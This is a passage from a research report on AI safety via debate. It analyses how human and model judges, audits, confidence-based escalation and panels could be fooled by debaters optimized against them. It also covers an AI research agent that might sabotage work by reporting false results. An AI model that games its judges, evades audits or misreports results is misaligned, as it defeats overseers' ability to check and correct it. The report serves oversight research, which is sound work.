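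Even a clean run covers only the kind of argument the researchers sampled. By the earlier limit on best-of-n, an attacker who chooses from k candidates succeeds with probability at most kp, even if they know exactly which ones will fool a person. Guaranteeing a success rate below 1% against 1,000 candidates would require p to be below 0.001%. Showing that would take about 300,000 clean trials, which would cost $1.35 million at $4.50 each. The guarantee would also no longer hold once further training changed what the debater writes.

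Researchers can instead test people on arguments that the attack produces. If a search against a model judge produces 300 different arguments and none fools a person, that search probably succeeds on people less than 1% of the time. The result wouldn't apply to a search that used human verdicts or a more accurate imitation of them.

Nobody can count a judge's failures on questions where experts disagree about the right answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that breaking a difficult research task into smaller ones will still leave such questions, for example how relevant an experiment is to deciding whether an AI system is scheming. It also warns that treating related research results as independent leads to overconfidence. The same mistake would make the 3/n limit too low.

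### What a safety case for debate needs from people

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent trains through debate so that it won't sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results.

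In their design, the judge is usually a simulation of human judgement. They call the simulation S and the human judgement it imitates H, and their argument needs two claims:

- H has limited systematic error when compared with the truth;
- S has limited systematic error when compared with H.

If H is wrong on at most 5% of questions and S differs from H on at most 3% of the same questions, S is wrong on at most 8%. Both figures must hold for the questions that reach the judge after the debaters have steered the debate. Irving's error rate ε has the same difficulty. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they worry mainly about errors that consistently favour certain arguments.

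To support the claim about H, they propose trial debates with people on questions that have known answers. They list three problems with this evidence. Performance in mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers, people may have biases that nobody has thought to test, and it isn't clear how much error would be acceptable. For the claim about S, they mainly worry that the simulated judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

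Experiments on model judges can be more useful for testing the claim about S. Researchers can search for arguments that S accepts, show them to people, and measure how often people's verdicts differ from S's. A weakness in S matters even if people don't share it, because the debaters train against S. But a general language model prompted to judge is a different system, so testing its resistance can't replace testing S itself.

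S's resistance to an attack doesn't show that S matches H either. If S rejects an argument that people fall for, it has become a better judge but a less faithful imitation of people. That helps during training but doesn't support the claim about human accuracy. Attacks on models can supply arguments that might also fool people, but failed attacks can't show that people have no weaknesses.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and say that their overall argument is not strong with current techniques. UK AISI's cognitive science agenda lists experiments that could help. These would test whether verdicts improve when people have more time, discuss the question, or can ask the stronger model their own questions. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the Recchia paper, calls for testing the effect of extra time on judges who start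 with a wrong belief.

Another question in the agenda is whether developers should give more weight to confident judges. Carro and colleagues found some support for this in ordinary debates, where accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among the most confident 28% of judgements. But this weighting would increase the influence of an attack that makes people confidently wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that mainstream judges who stayed wrong gained more confidence after consultancy than after debate, so the weighting may be riskier when no opponent replies.

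Another proposed experiment would test whether small changes to the inputs of an oversight protocol lead people to very different conclusions. Model judges could help choose which changes to test, since running them on thousands of rewordings is cheap. People would still need to judge a random sample of the rewordings that left the model's verdict unchanged, because some of those might still change a person's verdict.

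## Judging that combines people and models

The judge in debate training is often a model fitted to human verdicts, because training needs tens of thousands of quick verdicts and people can't judge every debate. People can still supply the examples the model learns from, check some of its verdicts or decide the hard cases. How well this protects against an attacker depends on which arguments reach a person and whether an argument that fools the model also fools that person.

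### The model judge as the target

The original debate proposal and the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues both rely on a model of human judgement for most verdicts. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to hack the judge unless something restricts them. For verdicts given by the model, debaters would only need to exploit the model's mistakes, including any that no person shares.

Irving counts the decisions about when to consult a person and how to train the judges as part of the design of the debate. Four designs for a mixed pipeline are:

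- a trained judge with audits, where a model learns from human verdicts and judges every debate, and people judge a random share again;
- escalation, where a model decides the debates it is confident about and passes the rest to people;
- advice, where a person gives every verdict after reading a model's opinion;
- a panel, where several judges vote on the debate or discuss it.

| Design | What an attacker must achieve | What it can query | Who reads the attack |
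|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge with audits | Fool the model, and either escape the audit or fool the auditor | The model's scores, plus audit results if they affect the reward | The model, and a person in the audited share |
| Escalation | Make the model confidently wrong, or leave it unsure and fool a person | The model's scores, plus human verdicts on the cases it passes on | The model, and a person only if the model is unsure |
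| Advice | Fool the person, with help from the model if the model is wrong too | The human verdicts, plus the model's advice if the attacker has a copy | Both, every time |
| Panel | Win enough votes | The result or the separate votes, and any model member it has a copy of | Every member |

During training, the reward gives a debater a form of query access to the judge, so it can adapt to the judge without seeing the model's weights or speaking to a person. If human verdicts affect the reward, training can adapt the debater to people as well as to the model.

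### Fooling two judges with one argument

Suppose a debater has 1,000 possible arguments for a false answer, of which 100 fool the model judge and 50 fool people. The debater sees only the model's verdicts, finds the 100 that fool it, and picks one at random. If the model's weaknesses are independent of people's, about five arguments fool both, so the chosen argument has a 5% chance of fooling people, the same as one picked at random from all 1,000. If all 50 arguments that fool people also fool the model, the chance is 50%.

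The protection a human judge adds therefore depends on how often attacks that fool the model also fool the person. The person stops 95% of the attacks that get past the model when the two judges' weaknesses are independent, but only half when the model shares every human weakness.

In the COVID-19 debates of Rahman and colleagues, people's mistakes overlapped with GPT-4o's more than chance would explain but far from completely, though nobody had optimized those arguments. The techniques that Liu and colleagues screened on models also swayed people, but without a comparison to unscreened techniques, the size of the overlap between what sways models and what sways people is unknown.

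A human judge offers much less protection if the attacker learns how people react. With five shared arguments among the 100, an attacker who tried them on people one at a time would find one after about 17 attempts on average. At $4.50 per verdict, those attempts would cost about $75.

The protection also requires that the false side win only if both judges accept it. For example, a developer could give no reward when the judges disagree. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68% of debates and are right in 94% of those. The debaters learn nothing from the other 32%. If either judge can settle a debate alone, adding a judge gives the attacker another way to win.

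### Passing uncertain cases to people

Escalation works when a judge's mistakes come with low confidence. Optimization tends to produce confident mistakes, because best-of-n keeps the argument with the highest score.

Suppose the model passes a debate to a person whenever its confidence is below 90%. Of the 100 arguments that lead it to the wrong verdict, 80 leave its confidence below 90% and 20 push it above. If the debater uses one of the 100 at random, a person sees the debate 80% of the time. If the debater uses the argument the model scores highest, no person sees it. A test on randomly chosen arguments would therefore suggest that a person would review most of the model's mistakes, even though no one would review the mistakes caused by optimized arguments.

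The debater can also get the debate escalated to a human judge by making an argument that leaves the model undecided. This helps the debater if people are easier to fool than the model on that subject.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a mathematical guarantee for a related system. Their model judge compares two texts and gives a verdict only if its confidence c(x) reaches a threshold λ. The guarantee concerns how often those verdicts match the majority of human annotators:

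P(model's verdict matches people's | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the rate of disagreement that the user will tolerate. The threshold comes from a calibration set, which is a few hundred cases with known human verdicts:

1. Start with a very high threshold and count how often the model disagrees with people on the cases above it.
2. From that count, calculate an upper confidence limit on the true rate of disagreement.
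3. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the limit exceeds α.

For instance, if the model agreed with people on all of its 22 most confident cases, the 90% upper limit on its disagreement rate would be just under 10%. The calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, which was 90% in the main tests.

Jung and colleagues also needed a better measure of confidence. A model's own probability for its verdict overstated how often people would agree with it. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap averaged 22 percentage points on one collection. They instead showed the model examples of several annotators' choices, asked it to judge as each annotator would, and averaged the results. This cut the gap to about 10 points.

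When a judge in the system isn't confident enough, the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident, the system gives no verdict. A developer could send those cases to people. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the system met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave a verdict on 56% of cases. Trusting GPT-4 whenever it reported at least 90% confidence gave a verdict on 90% of cases but met the target in only 42% of splits.

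The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. An optimizing attacker breaks this assumption because it chooses new cases for their effect on the judge. In Irving's terms, the calibration set contains natural questions and the attacker supplies induced ones. The rate of confident disagreement could be 10% on natural cases and 100% on the cases a trained debater produces.

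Jung and colleagues tested the system under one change of distribution, calibrating it on chatbot answers from one group of models and then applying it to answers from another. It still met its target more than 90% of the time, but those models had not optimized their answers against the judge. A developer could recalibrate on arguments from the current debater, though the guarantee would lapse again once training changed the debater.

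Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee is about agreement with people, so an argument that fools both the model and most people counts as a success. The system also doesn't identify cases where something has misled the model. On chatbot conversations, it withheld verdicts on cases that people also found debatable. An average of 82% of annotators agreed with the majority where it gave no verdict, compared with 90% where it gave one. An optimized argument need not look debatable, so the system may still give a verdict on it.

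*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a procedure in which a person accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks. Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim whatever the model says, so the guarantee doesn't depend on past cases. For example, a randomized check on the product of two large tables of numbers exposes a wrong product at least half the time. If the person carries out every check correctly, a wrong product survives five checks at most about 3% of the time.

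Human mistakes limit this method as well. One failed check rejects the claim, so a person who does each check correctly 98% of the time would accept a correct product in only about 90% of five-check reviews. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. Most debate questions also lack a check with a known chance of exposing an error. But where a critic can reduce the dispute to such a check, the check would protect against an optimized argument in a way that a confidence threshold can't.

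### Auditing a share of the verdicts

Random audits avoid the main weakness of escalation, because an attacker can't keep a debate from human review by making the model more confident. They are also affordable. The MATH training run described earlier used about 51,200 verdicts in 100 steps. At $4.50 per verdict, having people give all the verdicts would cost about $230,000, and having them give 5% would cost about $11,500.

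Suppose a debater wins 100 verdicts by exploiting the model, and auditors look at a random 5% of all verdicts. If the auditors always recognise an exploited verdict, the chance that they catch none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If the arguments fool the auditors half the time, it is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or 8%. For k exploited verdicts, an audited share a and a probability s that an exploit also fools the auditor,

P(none caught) = (1 − a(1 − s))ᵏ

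| How often the exploit also fools auditors | Chance that they catch none of 100 | Exploited verdicts needed for a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.6% | 59 |
| 5% | 0.8% | 62 |
| 50% | 8% | 119 |
| 65% | 17% | 170 |
| 90% | 61% | 598 |

The middle rows matter most for a judge trained on human verdicts. The better it imitates people, the more of their weaknesses it is likely to share, and the less a human audit adds. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted 65% of wrong answers about stories after the answering model was trained against a scorer trained on human verdicts, though auditors with more time and a critic's help might do better.

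Auditors are more likely to review an exploited verdict than to recognise it as an exploit. Suppose 100 of 10,000 verdicts are exploited and auditors review 500 at random. If auditors and the model ordinarily disagree on 10% of debates, the audit produces about 50 disagreements, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about seven. The exploited verdicts would add at most about five. The auditors would probably review at least one exploited verdict without anyone noticing a change.

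The number of disagreements would become informative only later. It would roughly double if the exploits grew to affect a tenth of all verdicts. Researchers could notice the exploits sooner by comparing audits from the beginning and end of training, and by looking for a pattern in the disagreements, such as a critic who always reverses position in the last turn. Auditors should judge without seeing the model's verdict, so that it doesn't sway them.

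Another decision is whether an audit changes the debater's reward. If a win is worth 1 and an audit only cancels a win it finds to be wrong, an argument that fools the model but never an auditor still earns 0.95 on average. A developer could add a penalty. With a 5% audit, a penalty of 19 reduces the average reward for that argument to zero:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0

An argument that fools auditors half the time would still earn 0.975 − 0.025 × 19 = 0.5 on average. The penalty removes the incentive to use tricks that work only on the model but leaves an incentive to find tricks that work on people. Keeping some audits out of the reward would give researchers a measure of human error that training doesn't directly optimize against. This would help only if they stopped or changed the training when those audits' results got worse.

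### People who receive a model's advice

People who defer to a model's advice are vulnerable to the same attacks as the model, because an argument that fools the model also leads it to support the false side. Giving people the final say may therefore be less safe than it looks, even though every attack has to get past a person.

Suppose a person simply adopts the model's opinion in a share d of debates and judges the rest independently. If an argument that fools the model would fool the person alone with probability t, it now fools them with probability

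d + (1 − d)t

With d = 40%, the figure rises from 5% to 43% in the independent case and from 50% to 70% in the case where the model shares every human weakness.

An ordinary accuracy test could miss this. If the person is right 80% of the time alone and the model 90%, the same deference raises the person's accuracy to 84%, even though it makes an attack on the model far more likely to succeed.

People seem to defer too much to language models. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, they did so even after researching GPT-4's answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which explanations from a language model helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept convincingly wrong answers. It also cites Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. Cognitive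 forcing makes people think about a problem themselves before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first.

None of these experiments included a debate argument optimized against the adviser, so they can't be used to estimate d for an attack. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning people who judge the same debate to receive correct advice, wrong advice or none. The wrong advice should come with the confidence and explanation the model produces when an optimized argument has fooled it.

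The form of the advice probably matters too. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, most of the benefit to model judges came from the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttals barely changed the verdicts. If people respond similarly, an adviser could show them one criticism and the line it refers to, without recommending a verdict. If the criticism is false, checking the line gives the person a reason to disagree with the adviser. Showing only one criticism would also leave a tired reader more attention for the check.

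### Panels of people

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, their case for juries is theoretical and leaves four questions open: how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether people and models should serve on the same jury. The experiments by Carro and colleagues give some early evidence on all four.

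Voting gave the best results for people. The team calculated the voting figures by reanalyzing its single-judge and deliberation experiments, combining individual verdicts into group decisions. In weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the judge's stated confidence.

| Human judges | Before debate | After debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
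| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Deliberation among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Deliberation with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gain from 45.8% to 65.3% is statistically significant (p = .028), but it compares weighted votes before and after the debate. It shows that debate helped groups, but is weaker evidence on whether groups did better than individuals. In the same data, 61.3% of individual verdicts after debate were correct, so weighted voting added about four points. The percentages fit 72 group decisions, which would give a standard error of almost six points. They also imply that weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct decisions by only two, from 45 to 47.

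One would expect voting to help a little. If three people are each right 61.3% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict will be right 66.7% of the time. Voting helps less if the same arguments mislead all three.

In the hybrid experiment, each person discussed the debate with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Everyone had three turns of up to 50 words. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion. This increase is consistent with three more correct answers among 105 people and could easily be chance.

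The set-up also prevented the danger described for advisers, because Carro and colleagues assigned the two models to opposite statements and one therefore always argued for the truth. In a real mixed panel, an optimized argument could lead both models to support the false statement. The experiment shows little about how people would respond to two models that confidently agree on a false answer.

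### Votes shared between people and models

Adding models to a human panel can make the panel easier to attack. Suppose an argument fools every model on the panel, the people vote independently, and a simple majority decides. The table shows how often the false side wins when the argument has a 5% or a 50% chance of fooling each person.

| Panel | 5% chance per person | 50% chance per person |
|---|---|---|
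| One person | 5% | 50% |
| Three people | 0.7% | 50% |
| Two people and one model | 10% | 75% |
| One person and two models | 100% | 100% |

If an attack fools every model on a three-judge panel, the attacker needs one human vote for a majority when the panel has two people, and none when it has only one. In the second case, the person still reads every debate, but their verdict can't change the result.

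Weighting by confidence can give a single model the same power. A model that reports 95 out of 100 outvotes two people who report 45 each. An attacker can use search to raise the model's confidence, so this weighting, which did best in ordinary debates, may do worst under attack. A developer could limit the combined weight of the models, or require at least one human vote before either side can win. The second rule restores the protection of the two-judge case, but it also lets a mistaken person block a correct verdict.

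### Panels of models with shared mistakes

A panel of models is much cheaper than a human panel, but attackers can also query it cheaply. Suppose 10% of arguments fool each of three model judges, and the judges' errors are independent. Then only 2.8% of arguments fool a majority, so an attacker needs about 106 samples for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 29 against a single judge. The longer search still costs very little, and the panel loses even this advantage when the judges' errors overlap.

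Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions. Their measure adapts Cohen's kappa in two ways. Observed agreement uses the probabilities two models give each option, so choosing the same wrong answer counts as agreement and choosing different wrong answers doesn't. Expected agreement is what two models as accurate as these would reach if their mistakes were independent, so the measure doesn't count agreement that comes only from both usually being right.

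Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This pattern held across the subjects within both question sets, and difficulty affected it only slightly. They warn that it could undermine juries of models, which developers may rely on more as people find mistakes harder to see.

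They also found that model judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges still showed the preference after they adjusted for accuracy. A debate judge or adviser that resembles the debater may therefore accept the debater's false answers too readily, even before anyone optimizes an argument.

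Using judges from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, as Goel and colleagues did, that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. It also found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct link between the models.

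In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote probably account for part of that gap. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which model was right.

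Forecasting gives a rough comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how closely the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini moved together on 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. When n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates reduces error as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

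n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Judges on the panel | Equivalent independent judges, ρ = 0.2 | Equivalent independent judges, ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

On these figures, three people are worth more than any number of models. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. An unlikely event also surprises forecasters together, which raises the correlation between their errors, whereas a debate question usually already has an answer.

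Model judges don't always agree. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of models assessed 60 debates between different models and was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. If the jurors disagreed because they noticed different flaws, an attacker would have to address all of their concerns at once. If their verdicts were merely noisy, the attacker could gain from trying again. The motions had no answer key, so the disagreement doesn't show which jurors were wrong or whether their mistakes overlapped.

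Carro and colleagues' results with model panels fit the warning about shared errors. A majority vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, and increasing the panel to seven brought no significant gain. The team had instructed some of the copies to hold a false belief about the topic, and when those copies were in the majority, the vote tended to preserve their error.

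Discussion could lower accuracy, which fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the three copies had to agree. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three copies had started with the true belief. The accuracy of those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When agreement was not required, judges in the minority that started with the true belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while judges in the minority that started with the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time.

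In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion instead raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of seven copies of one model it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%. The diverse judges also had different demographic profiles, so either the models or the profiles may explain the improvement. The team didn't test voting in diverse panels or optimize the arguments against any panel.

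Optimization may remove some of the benefit of using diverse judges, since Zhou's panel accepted many more wrong answers after a model had trained directly against it. A developer choosing judges for a panel should therefore search for arguments that fool the whole panel and measure how often the judges fail together on them. Two judges that rarely make the same mistake on ordinary debates may still share the few mistakes that such a search finds.
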